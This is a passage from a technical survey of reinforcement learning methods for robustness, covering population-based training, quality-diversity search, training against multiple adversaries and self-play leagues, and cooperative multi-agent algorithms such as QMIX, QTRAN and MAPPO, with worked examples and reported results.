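| A | 0.0010 | 62 | Carry on | 0.0010 | 70 |
| B | 0.0003 | 80 | Carry on | 0.0003 | 84 |
| C | 0.0030 | 15 | Copy B, multiply by 1.2 | 0.00036 | 88 |
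| D | 0.0001 | 41 | Carry on | 0.0001 | 55 |

At the second check, D copies C and multiplies by 0.8, which gives 0.000288. If D's network turns out best, it will have trained at 0.0003, then 0.00036, then 0.000288, a schedule the population produced without anyone specifying it in advance.

With 40 agents, this raised UNREAL's average score on a set of 3D game levels to 106% of human performance, from 93% with a random search that used the same number of agents. On four Atari games, it raised a different agent's score from 147% to 181%. Copying networks and adapting hyperparameters each helped somewhat alone, but the combination worked best. Training from scratch with the population's final hyperparameters did worse than the full method, so the hyperparameter schedule itself was useful. Populations of ten or fewer gave erratic results, and 20 to 40 agents were enough for consistent gains.

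Some of the benefit of population-based training comes from luck, because when one agent happens to find a reward early, the others can copy its network. *Multiple-Frequencies Population-Based Training* isolated this effect by giving 32 agents identical, fixed hyperparameters, so that only the copying remained. On a simulated two-legged runner, agents that copied each other still did better than 32 independent runs.

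The method's weakness is that it judges agents by their current score. Lowering the learning rate usually raises the score quickly because the agent settles on the nearest good solution. Agents that keep a high rate score worse for a while, and the population replaces them before their exploration can improve their scores. *Faster Improvement Rate Population Based Training* (2021) points out that good hand-made schedules instead keep the rate high for much of training. After a billion steps, plain population-based training had fallen behind random search on four of five simulated robots. On a two-legged walker, it scored 3,870, while random search scored 7,005.

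*Multiple-Frequencies Population-Based Training* addresses this problem by splitting the 32 agents into four groups, which compare agents every 1, 10, 25 or 50 million steps. A weak agent in a fast group can copy everything from an agent in a slow group. Agents in slow groups can copy only the network from fast groups, so the fast groups' low learning rates cannot spread to them. The walker's score rose to 9,545, and the method beat random search on all five robots.

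The same idea also helps with large language models. Xu, Petrenko and colleagues (2026), in *Population-Based Post-Training for Large Language Models*, trained eight copies of a model side by side by reinforcement learning on puzzles, mathematics and tool use. Some settings make a training step much slower than others, so they compare the models at equal computing time instead of equal steps. A model copies a better one only if it lags far behind, and if the gap is smaller it just changes its settings. These are the average accuracies on a set of logic puzzles, late in training:

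| Starting settings | Eight independent runs | Copying only | Copying and changing settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carefully tuned | 75.4% | 77.7% | 77.6% |
| Plausible but poor | 40.9% | 70.1% | 76.4% |

With tuned settings, the best model from the population barely beat the best independent one (78.1% against 78.0%). The population mostly helped by rescuing runs that would otherwise have failed. This is valuable to a laboratory because a collapsed run wastes a lot of money, but it addresses only training failures, and none of these experiments changed the environment between training and test.

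As with other tuners, an engineer who wants a robust policy has to include robustness in the score, which here determines which agents copy which others. Measuring robustness requires extra test runs at every check.

### When the population's experience misleads

Evolutionary algorithms train networks without gradients by randomly changing their weights, keeping the variants with high returns, and repeating the process. This explores widely but learns slowly, so hybrids add one agent that learns by gradient descent from a shared buffer of all the agents' experience. The evolving agents add varied experience to the buffer, and the algorithm periodically copies the learner's network into their population.

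Zheng and Cheng (2023), in *Rethinking Population-assisted Off-policy Reinforcement Learning*, show that this gift can do harm. The learner's update should give each state a weight that matches how often the learner itself visits it. Let $\rho(s)$ be the population's frequency of visits to state $s$ divided by the learner's, and let $\alpha$ be the population's share of the data. The policy update then behaves as if the value of each action were

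$$Q^{\alpha}(s,a) = Q(s,a) + \alpha\,(\rho(s)-1)\,Q(s,a)$$

Suppose half of the training data comes from the population and half from the learner. An aisle that the population visits three times as often as the learner then gets twice the weight it would have in the learner's own data, because 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 3 = 2. An aisle that the population never enters gets half the weight. A network with limited capacity will therefore improve its behaviour in places where the learner seldom goes, at the expense of the places where it works. The critic also becomes less accurate in the states the learner visits, where its errors matter most.

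Zheng and Cheng made sure that the population's data had high returns, and the problem still appeared. On two simulated robots, a hopper and a walker, the evolving population did better than the learner that was supposed to benefit from it. The population and the learner also differed most in their choice of actions on these two tasks.

They fix this by keeping two buffers and drawing a fixed share of every training batch from the learner's own experience. The table gives the learner's final return.

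| Robot | No population | 10% own data | 25% | 50% | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,236 | 3,374 | 3,109 | 3,671 | **3,765** |
| Walker | 5,325 | 4,988 | **5,534** | 5,528 | 5,495 |
| Ant | 5,751 | 6,693 | **6,700** | 5,716 | 5,888 |
| HalfCheetah | **15,157** | 13,871 | 14,691 | 14,512 | 13,922 |

The hopper needed mostly its own data, the four-legged ant gained from other agents' experience, and the runner did best without a population. The share of data to take from other agents is therefore another hyperparameter to tune. An engineer can also deploy the average of the evolving networks. On the hopper, this average scored between 3,848 and 3,968, higher than every version of the learner.

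### Keeping a collection of behaviours

Searching for the best policy discards everything that is second best today. Take the fast, steady and cautious policies from the first section, which earned 100, 88 and 75 on the floor that suited each of them best compared with its rivals. If the robot keeps all three and can tell which floor it is on, its average return is 0.6 × 100 + 0.3 × 88 + 0.1 × 75 = 93.9. The best single policy averaged 86.6. The worst case is 75, as good as that of the cautious policy alone. For a collection $\pi_1, \dots, \pi_n$ in a changed environment $M$, the figure that matters is

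$$\max_i\, J(\pi_i; M)$$

Most policies in the collection can fail, as long as some still perform well. *AutoQD* (2025) applies this standard to diverse policies on simulated robots with altered mass, counting how many keep at least 90% or 70% of the best original return.

Researchers call the search for such collections quality-diversity search. Its best-known algorithm is MAP-Elites, which Mouret and Clune (2015), in *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites*, describe in full. The user chooses a measure of performance, such as speed, and a few features in which solutions should differ, such as how much a robot uses each leg. The features define a grid, and each cell holds the best solution found so far with those features. The algorithm fills some cells with random solutions and then repeats four steps:

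1. Pick a random occupied cell and copy its solution.
2. Change the copy at random.
3. Run it, and measure its performance and its features.
4. Put it in the cell that matches its features if that cell is empty or holds a worse solution. Otherwise discard it.

A slow gait that spares the left front leg therefore never competes with a fast gait that relies on it. But a small change to a gait in one cell can produce the best gait yet for another. Some cells may stay empty because no solution could have those features (for example, a robot can't walk with all its feet in the air) or because the search failed to find one.

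*Robots that can adapt like animals* (Cully, Clune and colleagues, 2014) used such a grid to let a six-legged robot recover from damage. The features were the shares of time each foot spent on the ground, with five possible values per leg, giving 5⁶ = 15,625 cells. The search ran entirely in simulation with an intact robot and filled about 13,000 of them.

When the real robot notices that it has slowed down, it tries gaits from the grid. It doesn't need to know what broke. After each trial it corrects its predictions for similar gaits as well:

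$$\mu(x) = \mathcal{P}(x) + \mathbf{k}^\top \mathbf{K}^{-1}\,(\text{measured speeds} - \text{predicted speeds})$$

$\mathcal{P}(x)$ is the simulated speed of gait $x$, and $\mathbf{k}$ and $\mathbf{K}$ express how similar the gaits are. Suppose a gait with a predicted speed of 0.30 m/s reaches only 0.10. The prediction for a related gait with a similarity of 0.5 then drops from 0.28 to 0.28 − 0.5 × 0.20 = 0.18. An unrelated gait keeps its prediction of 0.24 and becomes the better candidate. The actual rule also favours gaits whose speeds are uncertain. The search stops once a measured speed exceeds 90% of the best remaining prediction.

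| Damage | Standard hand-designed gait | Gait after recovery |
|---|---|---|
| One leg shortened by half | 0.04 m/s | 0.24 m/s |
| One leg without power | 0.03 m/s | 0.22 m/s |
| One leg missing | 0.04 m/s | 0.21 m/s |
| Two legs missing | 0.05 m/s | 0.17 m/s |

Recovery typically took about a minute and eight trials. The hand-designed gait is a weak baseline because nobody built it to cope with a missing leg. Searching without the grid is a more informative comparison, and the same kind of trial-and-error search over the 36 numbers that define a gait found none that worked. The robot needs a camera to measure its speed, so a warehouse robot that receives no signal about its deliveries could not use the method.

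Later work has moved part of the search out of the simulator. The method in *From Tabula Rasa to Emergent Abilities* (2025) collects diverse skills on a real four-legged robot. When the researchers disabled joints, switching among these skills beat an agent that learns a world model in all but one of the real-robot damage scenarios, though with only two runs each. In simulation, when whole legs failed, a competing method that keeps only near-optimal skills did better. A collection can evidently be too broad, because finding varied skills takes effort that could have gone into improving each one.

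Choosing from a collection is also vulnerable to lucky trials, a problem the previous section described for random seeds. A damaged robot may walk well once and then stumble. *Persistent Profile-Guided Reset-Free Recovery Improves Final Gait Selection after Irreversible Leg Damage* (2026) therefore considers how each gait is likely to perform over repeated use, and uses a separate run to measure the gait finally selected.

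### One policy per preference, or one network for all

A collection of policies can also cover different goals, so that a warehouse can switch from a fast policy to a frugal one without retraining. The policies should lie along the Pareto front, and the simplest way to get them is to train one for each set of weights on the objectives. The number of sets grows quickly with the number of objectives. If the weights vary in steps of 0.1, there are 11 sets for two objectives, 66 for three, and 286 for four.

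A rival approach trains a single network that takes the weights $\mathbf{w}$ as an additional input, $\pi(a \mid o, \mathbf{w})$. The two works that Garau-Luis and colleagues cite for "policy per preference" illustrate both approaches. Jie Xu and colleagues (2020) maintain a population and predict which pairing of policy and weights would improve the front most with further training. Runzhe Yang and colleagues (2019) train one network for all preferences instead of a population.

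The single network learns more from each trip, because the same trip can train it for every possible set of weights if the log records time and energy separately. It can also handle weights between those it was trained on. But all preferences share its parameters, so their gradients can conflict. A network that blends smoothly between policies may also do badly where the best policy changes suddenly. In the example with two customers, the best policy under a weighted sum switches from serving only B to serving only A when the weight on A passes 0.5.

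Separate policies don't interfere with each other, and an archive can keep any policy that no other policy dominates, however it arose. This includes the policy of the robot that alternates between customers, which no weighted sum would select. If such a policy appears halfway through training, an archive keeps it, but a network trained on weighted sums will overwrite it. For two or three objectives with known priorities, a set of policies is easy to inspect and test one by one. With many objectives, the single network is probably the only practical choice.

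### Why one adversary is not enough

In adversarial training, a second learner tries to make the agent fail. Vinitsky and colleagues let this adversary add a small perturbation to the agent's motor commands and reward it with the negative of the agent's reward. This resembles the game against nature in a robust MDP, except that the opponent is a neural network that must be trained.

Training against a single adversary can leave an agent vulnerable to disturbances that adversary doesn't produce. Suppose the robot crosses a loading bay, and the adversary can make the wind blow from the left or the right.

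| Robot's policy | Wind from the left | Wind from the right | Even mix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lean left | 10 | 0 | 5 |
| Lean right | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| Walk carefully | 6 | 6 | **6** |

Walking carefully gives the robot the best worst-case reward. But against an adversary that always blows from the left, the robot gets more reward by leaning left, so it learns to do that. The adversary then switches sides, the robot follows, and neither settles on a strategy. Whenever training stops, the robot leans one way and falls over if the wind comes from the other side or dies down. An adversary that picks a side at random at every moment doesn't help much, because its pushes cancel out and the robot never meets a steady wind. If there are two adversaries, one on each side, and one is chosen at random for each episode, the robot's best response is to walk carefully.

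Vinitsky and colleagues built this into training. At the start of each episode the algorithm draws one of $n$ adversaries with equal probability, and each adversary learns only from the episodes it takes part in:

$$\max_\theta\, \min_{\phi_1} \cdots \min_{\phi_n}\; \mathbb{E}_{i}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t\, r\big(s_t,\; a_t + \alpha\, \bar a^{\,i}_t\big)\Big]$$

$\theta$ stands for the agent's parameters, $\phi_i$ for those of adversary $i$, $\bar a^{\,i}_t$ for that adversary's push, and $\alpha$ for the push's strength. Nothing forces the adversaries to differ, but they start from different random weights, and if the agent specialises against one, the others can earn more reward by attacking in other ways.

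To see whether agents had specialised, the researchers swapped adversaries between training runs. Agents trained with one adversary did well against their own but very badly against those from other runs, so their final training scores overstated how safe they were. Agents trained with three adversaries performed well against all of them. Those three may simply have been weaker opponents, so a separate test, which changed the friction of individual body parts in ways that no adversary had imitated, matters more. The figures are average returns over ten runs.

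| Robot | No adversary | Randomised simulator | 1 adversary | 3 adversaries | 5 adversaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 472 | **1,636** | 913 | 1,598 | 1,565 |
| HalfCheetah | 5,592 | 3,656 | 5,664 | 6,046 | **6,406** |
| Ant | 2,908 | **3,613** | 3,206 | 3,272 | 3,203 |

Training against several adversaries clearly beat training against one on the hopper and the runner, but the difference on the ant was negligible. Randomisation performed best on the hopper and the ant, but it had an advantage because the researchers gave it the ranges of mass and friction from which they derived the tests. Adversarial training did not require those ranges and did not collapse on the runner, as randomisation did. Randomisation is therefore the better choice when an engineer knows what is likely to vary, and adversaries are more attractive when nobody knows.

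On the hopper, performance in this test rose as the number of adversaries increased to three, then roughly declined. The total amount of experience was fixed, so each adversary learned from fewer episodes as more were added, and the agent may have spent its time beating poorly trained opponents. Vinitsky and colleagues suggest this explanation but did not test it directly.

### Cycles, leagues and capture the flag

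In a competitive game, the opponents are part of the task. The simplest way to provide them is self-play, where an agent trains against its own latest version. But self-play can lead the agent in circles. In rock-paper-scissors, an agent that always plays rock can learn to always play paper, then scissors, then rock again. Each version beats the previous one in every game, so a chart of recent wins looks like steady progress, even though the agent is back where it began after three rounds.

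The solution is to keep the old versions of the agent. Policy-space response oracles, which Marc Lanctot and colleagues introduced in 2017, maintain a growing set of policies. The algorithm plays all of them against each other, records the results in a table, and uses the table to compute the best mixture of policies. It then trains a new policy by reinforcement learning to beat that mixture, adds it to the set, and repeats.

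| Round | Policies in the set | Best mixture | What beats the mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Rock | Always rock | Paper |
| 2 | Rock, paper | Always paper | Scissors |
| 3 | Rock, paper, scissors | One third each | Nothing |

In round 3 the process stops at the equilibrium, the mixture of strategies that no opponent can exploit. Real games have far more than three strategies, the learned responses are only approximate, and the number of pairings grows with the square of the set's size. In such games the procedure still gives a direction for training, but it is not guaranteed to finish.

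DeepMind's Capture the Flag agents, published in 2019, combined training against other agents with population-based training. Thirty agents learned together in a first-person game in which two teams try to steal each other's flag. Each match used a newly generated map and drew teammates and opponents from the population. Better agents were copied and their settings adjusted, including how much each agent valued events such as picking up a flag. The trained agents won more often than strong human players. Garau-Luis and colleagues cite this work under partial observability. The agents used recurrent memory to deal with what they could not see, and the varied population meant that they could not rely on the habits of a single opponent or teammate.

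DeepMind trained AlphaStar, its agent for the strategy game StarCraft II, in a league of specialised agents. Main agents were meant to become strong against everyone, while exploiters were meant to find weaknesses in the main agents or in the league as a whole. The league saved old versions and matched the main agents mostly against those that still beat them. One such rule selects an opponent in proportion to $(1-x)^2$, where $x$ is the share of games the agent wins against that opponent. An agent with win rates of 90%, 50% and 20% against three opponents would play them 1%, 28% and 71% of the time. AlphaStar reached a rating above 99.8% of ranked human players, though this was not due to the league alone, because its training began with imitating human games.

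The best opponent to train against can depend on the level. In Samvelyan's experiments with two-player games, the opponent with the highest average regret and the level with the highest average regret did not necessarily make the hardest pair. Choosing them separately can therefore miss the pair from which the agent would learn most.

### A superhuman player with a simple weakness

The best evidence on the limits of self-play comes from Go. KataGo, a program that learned largely by playing against itself, is far stronger than any human. In 2022, Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues froze a copy of it and trained an adversary solely to beat that copy. The adversary won nearly every game, although human amateurs could easily beat it. Its most successful trick was to get KataGo to build a ring of stones around a smaller group. KataGo failed to detect the danger to the ring until it was too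 late to save it. People learned the trick and, without a computer's help, used it to beat strong programs.

At a true equilibrium, no such opponent could exist. KataGo was strong against the players it had met, but its training had rarely led to positions in which this weakness made it lose. The test is severe because the adversary could play unlimited games against an opponent that never changed. A deployed robot may be in the same situation, since its policy is often fixed and the conditions that make it fail can recur every day.

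Later defences helped only partly. Researchers trained Go programs on examples of the attack, repeatedly alternated between training new attackers and new defenders, and tried a different network design. Some of the resulting programs resisted the attacks they had been trained on, but newly trained adversaries still found ways to win. A league with exploiters has the same problem, because it removes only the weaknesses its exploiters find, and nobody knows how many remain.

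Quality-diversity search can look for weaknesses more systematically. In *Multi-Agent Diagnostics for Robustness via Illuminated Diversity*, Samvelyan, Paglieri and colleagues (2024) used it to examine TiZero, a team of simulated footballers that had trained for 45 days. They divided the pitch into a grid of 160 cells by ball position and filled it with starting situations in which TiZero did worse than at least one of 51 reference teams, most of them earlier versions of TiZero, would have done. In some of these situations TiZero wasted chances near the opponent's goal, misjudged the offside rule or scored own goals. The grid can show engineers where the team needs more training, but the search can miss weaknesses that TiZero shares with all the reference teams.

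### Partners for strangers

Agents that learn to cooperate can adapt too closely to their partners. Suppose two robots learn to share a narrow aisle by keeping to the left, while another pair, trained separately, learns to keep to the right. The robots in each pair pass each other safely, but a robot from one pair will collide with a robot from the other. Vinitsky and colleagues cite evidence of this from Lanctot's team, who swapped partners between separately trained pairs and found that the new pairs failed at their task.

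Training with varied partners can help an agent cooperate with unfamiliar ones. In 2021, DJ Strouse and colleagues at DeepMind trained several agents by self-play on a simplified version of the cooking game Overcooked, each from a different random seed. They saved copies of each agent at the beginning, middle and end of training. They then trained a new agent with all these copies, which differed in habits and skill. The new agent cooperated better with unfamiliar partners, including people, than agents trained by self-play alone or with a model of human behaviour.

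Agents trained with different seeds don't necessarily behave differently, since they may all learn to keep left. Researchers can reward partners for being different, but a partner rewarded for being incompatible may learn to sabotage the task. Training against a more hostile opponent often helps in a contest, but an agent learns nothing from a partner that deliberately blocks the aisle, because no policy could succeed with it.

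A single network can also control every agent in a population. *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (Marco Cusumano-Towner and colleagues, 2025) trained one driving policy over 1.6 billion simulated kilometres. Every car used the same network, but each received its own random reward weights as an input, so some drove aggressively and others carefully. Conditioning one policy on reward weights is an alternative to training separate policies along the Pareto front, and here it was used to produce varied traffic.

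### What populations cost

| Work | Population | Reported cost |
|---|---|---|
| Cully and colleagues | One grid of about 13,000 gaits | 40 million simulated trials, about two weeks on one multi-core computer |
| Vinitsky and colleagues | Up to 11 adversaries | About $100 of rented computing for the whole paper |
| *Multiple-Frequencies Population-Based Training* | 32 agents | About 30 hours on two A100 GPUs for the longest runs |
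| Xu and colleagues | 8 language models | 2,112 or 2,880 GPU-hours, depending on the benchmark |
| AlphaStar | 12 learning agents | 44 days, with 32 of Google's TPU chips per agent |

Most of this spread comes from the size of the networks and the length of the games, and little comes from the size of the population. Adding adversaries can require almost no extra computing resources, because a computer can process several small networks together and the total experience stays the same. In population-based training, eight agents finish as quickly as one but use about eight times the computing power, so the fair comparison is with eight independent runs.

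The two approaches also differ in when the agent adapts. A robot with a grid of gaits does most of its preparation before deployment, but still needs about a minute of trials each time something breaks. An agent trained against opponents has no such delay, but it has nothing to switch to when it meets an opponent it can't handle.

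## Methods made for several learners

In a warehouse fleet, every robot has to do useful work and all of them learn at the same time, whereas most agents in a population exist to improve one policy. Researchers usually model such a team as a decentralised partially observable MDP (Dec-POMDP). At each step, agent $i$ chooses an action $u_i$ using only $\tau_i$, its own history of observations and actions. The joint action $\mathbf{u} = (u_1, \dots, u_N)$ then determines the next state and a single reward $r(s, \mathbf{u})$ shared by the whole team.

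For each robot, its partner is part of the environment. If the partner changes its policy, the same action in the same place starts to have different results, even though the warehouse has not changed. *A Modular Perspective for Modeling MARL Systems* (Maisonhaute, Soulié and Michel, 2026) distinguishes this from ordinary non-stationarity, which comes from the environment itself.

A shared reward also makes it hard to tell which robot earned it. Suppose one robot drives away from a box it should have picked up, while its partner delivers another. The team receives +1, and the first robot learns to drive away from boxes. Another problem is that the number of joint actions grows exponentially with the number of robots. If each robot has 10 actions, two robots have 100 joint actions and six have a million.

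### A crate that takes two robots

Suppose two robots meet at a heavy crate, and each can lift, wait or drive on. If both lift, the team earns 8. If only one lifts, the crate tips over and the team loses 12. If neither lifts, nothing happens. The payoffs come from a small game in Son, Kim and colleagues (2019), *QTRAN*:

| | Partner lifts | Partner waits | Partner drives on |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Lift** | 8 | −12 | −12 |
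| **Wait** | −12 | 0 | 0 |
| **Drive on** | −12 | 0 | 0 |

Both robots should lift. Early in training, however, the partner acts more or less at random, and a robot that averages its results gets

$$\text{lift: } \frac{8 - 12 - 12}{3} = -5.33, \qquad \text{wait or drive on: } \frac{-12 + 0 + 0}{3} = -4$$

Each robot therefore lifts less often, which makes lifting even less worthwhile for the other. If the partner lifts with probability $p$, lifting is worth $20p - 12$ and waiting is worth $-12p$, so lifting is better only when $p$ is above 0.375. A random partner lifts with probability 0.333, so the robots start just below the threshold and gradually learn not to make the best joint choice. Researchers call this failure relative overgeneralisation.

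### Learning as if alone

In independent Q-learning, each agent runs ordinary Q-learning on its own observations and the team reward:

$$Q_i(\tau_i, u_i) \leftarrow Q_i(\tau_i, u_i) + \eta\,\big[\,r + \gamma \max_{u'} Q_i(\tau_i', u') - Q_i(\tau_i, u_i)\,\big]$$

This scales to any number of robots, because no network has to represent joint actions. But it isn't guaranteed to converge, even with unlimited exploration (Rashid, Samvelyan and colleagues, 2020, *Monotonic Value Function Factorisation for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*). In the crate game, the robots learn the averages above and stop lifting.

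One group of remedies makes the learners optimistic. In the simplest version, an agent ignores every update that would lower its estimate of an action's value, so it remembers that lifting once earned 8 and that waiting never earned more than 0. This rule provably finds the best joint action in small deterministic tasks that have only one. When outcomes are random, the agent overvalues risky actions that happened to succeed once.

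Hysteretic Q-learning is a compromise that uses a smaller step size to lower estimates than to raise them. If the step size for lowering is a tenth of the one for raising and the partner acts at random, the estimates in the crate game settle around 4.7 for lifting and −0.6 for the alternatives. Both robots then learn to lift. The ratio of the step sizes is another hyperparameter, and a ratio that works for the crate may make estimates too optimistic for a slippery ramp.

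### Central critics, separate actors

Robots often learn in a simulator, where the algorithm has access to every robot's observations and actions. Centralised training with decentralised execution uses this information during training and lets each robot act on its own observations afterwards. Actor-critic methods suit this arrangement because only the actor has to run on the robot.

MADDPG, which Ryan Lowe and colleagues introduced in 2017, gives every agent its own critic $Q_i$ with the observations and actions of all agents as input. The actor $\mu_i$ produces a continuous action, such as a motor command, from the agent's own observation $o_i$, and training adjusts it in the direction that the critic rates higher:

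$$\nabla_{\theta_i} J = \mathbb{E}\Big[\nabla_{\theta_i}\, \mu_i(o_i)\; \nabla_{u_i} Q_i(o_1, \dots, o_N, u_1, \dots, u_N)\Big|_{u_i = \mu_i(o_i)}\Big]$$

The critic's input includes the partner's action, so the partner's changing behaviour no longer looks like an unexplained change in the environment. Separate critics also let agents have different or opposing rewards. However, each critic's input grows with the size of the team.

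COMA (Jakob Foerster and colleagues, 2018) uses one critic for the whole team and addresses the question of credit. It compares the value of the joint action with the average value the team would have had if agent $i$ had chosen differently and everyone else had done the same:

$$A_i(s, \mathbf{u}) = Q(s, \mathbf{u}) - \sum_{u_i'} \pi_i(u_i' \mid \tau_i)\, Q\big(s, (\mathbf{u}_{-i}, u_i')\big)$$

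Here $\mathbf{u}_{-i}$ stands for the other agents' actions. A robot that drives away from a box while its partner makes a delivery gets no credit for the delivery, since it would have happened anyway.

In the crate game, a central critic can represent all nine payoffs exactly, but the robots may still not learn to lift. With random policies, lifting has a COMA advantage of 8 + 5.33 = 13.33 if the partner also lifts and −12 + 4 = −8 if it does not. Since the partner fails to lift two times out of three, the average advantage of lifting is −0.89, compared with +0.44 for waiting. The counterfactual comparison removes noise caused by the partner, but the actor still adapts to the partner's current behaviour, so COMA starts to drift in the same direction as independent learners.

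MAPPO applies PPO to teams. For each agent it maximises

$$L_i = \mathbb{E}\Big[\min\big(\rho_i A_i,\; \text{clip}(\rho_i,\, 1-\epsilon,\, 1+\epsilon)\, A_i\big)\Big], \qquad \rho_i = \frac{\pi_\theta(u_i \mid \tau_i)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(u_i \mid \tau_i)}$$

PPO's clipping removes the incentive to change an action's probability by more than a set proportion, such as 20%, in one round of training. MAPPO calculates the advantage $A_i$ with a value function $V(s)$ that receives global information. Independent PPO (IPPO) uses the same formula, but its value function receives only the agent's own observations. *The Surprising Effectiveness of PPO in Cooperative Multi-Agent Games* (Yu, Velu and colleagues, 2021) defines both methods this way. Neither value function takes the joint action as input, so neither method can measure how much a particular agent contributed.

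### Splitting a joint value into parts

Value-based methods need a way for each robot to find its part of the best joint action by itself. Son and colleagues call the required condition individual-global-max (IGM):

$$\arg\max_{\mathbf{u}} Q_{\text{tot}}(\boldsymbol{\tau}, \mathbf{u}) = \Big(\arg\max_{u_1} Q_1(\tau_1, u_1),\; \dots,\; \arg\max_{u_N} Q_N(\tau_N, u_N)\Big)$$

If the robots' individually best actions together form the best joint action, six robots with 10 actions each can find that joint action by comparing 60 individual values instead of a million joint ones.

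Value decomposition networks (VDN) satisfy the condition with a simple sum:

$$Q_{\text{tot}}(\boldsymbol{\tau}, \mathbf{u}) = \sum_{i=1}^N Q_i(\tau_i, u_i)$$

QMIX replaces the sum with a small neural network, the mixer, and requires only that raising an agent's value never lowers the joint value:

$$\frac{\partial Q_{\text{tot}}}{\partial Q_i} \ge 0 \quad \text{for every agent } i$$

QMIX keeps its mixer monotonic by never letting the mixer's weights be negative. A second network computes those weights from the full state, so the same individual values can combine differently in different situations. Neither network is needed after training. QMIX can represent cases where teamwork brings extra reward, such as a task where the team gets a reward of 1 if one agent helps and 8 if two do. A monotonic mixer can represent this, but a sum of individual values can't, because the second helper adds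 more than the first.

The crate game breaks the monotonicity condition. Lifting is a robot's best action if its partner lifts and its worst otherwise, so no ranking of the robot's actions holds in both cases. Son and colleagues trained three methods on the game for 20,000 steps of entirely random actions. The table shows the joint values each method learned.

| | Both lift | One lifts | Neither lifts | Resulting choice |
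|---|---|---|---|---|
| True payoff | 8 | −12 | 0 | Both lift |
| VDN | −5.42 | −4.70 to −3.87 | −3.63 to −3.02 | Neither lifts |
| QMIX | −8.08 | −8.08 | 0.01 to 0.03 | Neither lifts |
| QTRAN | 8.00 | About −12 | About 0 | Both lift |

VDN fails for almost the same reason as independent learning. Its best-fitting sum ranks each robot's actions by their average payoff against a random partner. QMIX learned nearly the correct value for the outcomes in which neither robot lifts, and gave the other five outcomes roughly their average payoff, $(8 - 4 \times 12)/5 = -8$.

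QMIX did not have to fail, however. *MAVEN*, a 2019 paper on exploration in teams, notes that a method that cannot represent the true values may still learn the best policy. In the crate game, for example, a monotonic function could assign 8 to both robots lifting and −6 to everything else, which would make them lift. Its total squared error would be 288, lower than the 320 for QMIX's solution, so training settled on a worse fit than monotonicity allows. *MAVEN* also proves, for a related family of games, that more exploration within a fixed training time can lower QMIX's chance of finding the best joint action. *Weighted QMIX* (2020) responds to this weakness by giving better joint actions more weight in the loss.

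QTRAN learns an unrestricted joint value $Q_{\text{jt}}$ alongside the individual ones. It then trains the individual values to satisfy

$$\sum_i Q_i(\tau_i, u_i) - Q_{\text{jt}}(\boldsymbol{\tau}, \mathbf{u}) + V_{\text{jt}}(\boldsymbol{\tau}) \;\begin{cases} = 0 & \text{if } \mathbf{u} = \bar{\mathbf{u}} \\ \ge 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

where $\bar{\mathbf{u}}$ combines every agent's own favourite action and $V_{\text{jt}}$ is a correction for what the agents cannot observe. The sum has to be right only for $\bar{\mathbf{u}}$ and may overestimate everything else. In the crate game, one learned sum is 6.13 where the true payoff is −12. This does no harm, because 6.13 is still below the 8 for lifting together.

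Son and colleagues also tested a game in which at least two predators must catch prey together, and they lose points if one tries alone. When the penalty was small, all the methods learned to hunt. With four predators and larger penalties, VDN and QMIX learned to run away from the prey. The basic version of QTRAN also failed at the largest penalty, while a variant with a stricter condition kept improving.

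QTRAN's theoretical advantage has not carried over to harder tasks. Enforcing its conditions exactly would take too much computation, so the algorithm only penalises violations, and Rashid and colleagues found that this worked poorly on StarCraft. *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) adds that the proofs show that QTRAN satisfies IGM, but not that it can represent every function that does.

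### The StarCraft surprise

Rashid and colleagues also introduced the field's most popular benchmark, the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge (SMAC). Each agent controls one unit in a small battle against the game's built-in opponent and observes only its surroundings. QMIX clearly beat independent Q-learning, VDN and COMA, especially on harder maps. These results seemed to confirm that teams need a joint value function.

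Within months, Schroeder de Witt, Gupta and colleagues (2020) challenged this view in *Is Independent Learning All You Need in the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge?* Their independent PPO agents outperformed QMIX on three difficult maps. Removing the clipping of policy updates ruined the results, and lowering the learning rate of an unclipped method did not have the same benefit. The researchers suggest that clipping prevents some of the damaging policy changes that non-stationarity can cause. This explanation is plausible but not established, because they did not measure the non-stationarity itself.

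Yu and colleagues then tuned MAPPO, IPPO and QMIX with searches of equal size. These are median win rates on four of the harder maps:

| Battle | MAPPO | IPPO | QMIX |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 against 24, in a corridor | 100% | 98.4% | 84.4% |
| 6 against 8 | 88.3% | 84.4% | 9.4% |
| 8 against 9, mixed units | 84.4% | 82.8% | 82.8% |
| 27 against 30 | 93.8% | 69.5% | 39.1% |

Schroeder de Witt and colleagues quoted a 0% win rate for MAPPO on the corridor map, taken from an early report on the method. A gap between 0% and 100% on one map suggests that implementation and tuning can matter more than whether the critic is centralized.

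The centralised critic made a clearer difference in Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players can see everyone's cards except their own. MAPPO and IPPO averaged 23.9 and 24.0 points out of 25 with two players, but 23.0 and 20.8 with five. The information a single player lacks matters more in the larger game, although Yu and colleagues ran as few as three seeds per setting. In simulated football, PPO scored in 88% of attempts in one scenario and QMIX in 8%. Each player's observation already contained the full state, so this comparison doesn't test the benefit of a central critic.

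### Winning without looking

SMAC battles begin with the same units in the same places and involve very little randomness. In *SMACv2*, Ellis, Cook and colleagues (2022) tested whether agents could win by repeating a memorised sequence of actions. They trained policies whose only inputs were the agent's identity and the number of steps since the start. On several easy maps, these policies won as often as normal ones, and in the battle of 27 against 30 they still reached high win rates. Training failed to produce a good policy on only four maps.

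This weakens SMAC as a test of robustness, since a memorised sequence will usually fail if an enemy starts somewhere else. But it doesn't fully explain the success of independent PPO (IPPO), which did well on the corridor and the battles of 6 against 8 and 8 against 9, three of the four maps where blind policies failed. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues offer another explanation, that moving step by step turns a hard simultaneous choice into a series of easier ones. A unit can see its neighbour start to retreat and then follow it, whereas the robots at the crate have to commit at the same moment. The researchers also confirmed that IPPO is in principle prone to relative overgeneralisation.

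SMACv2 draws new unit types and starting positions for every battle and gives units their true sight and attack ranges, with a minimum attack range. Policies that can't observe the battle fail on all its maps. MAPPO and IPPO performed almost identically, while QMIX generally did better than MAPPO, the reverse of what Yu and colleagues found. QMIX's final lead was large on only two maps, and MAPPO was still improving on several when training stopped after 10 million steps. These results come from three seeds.

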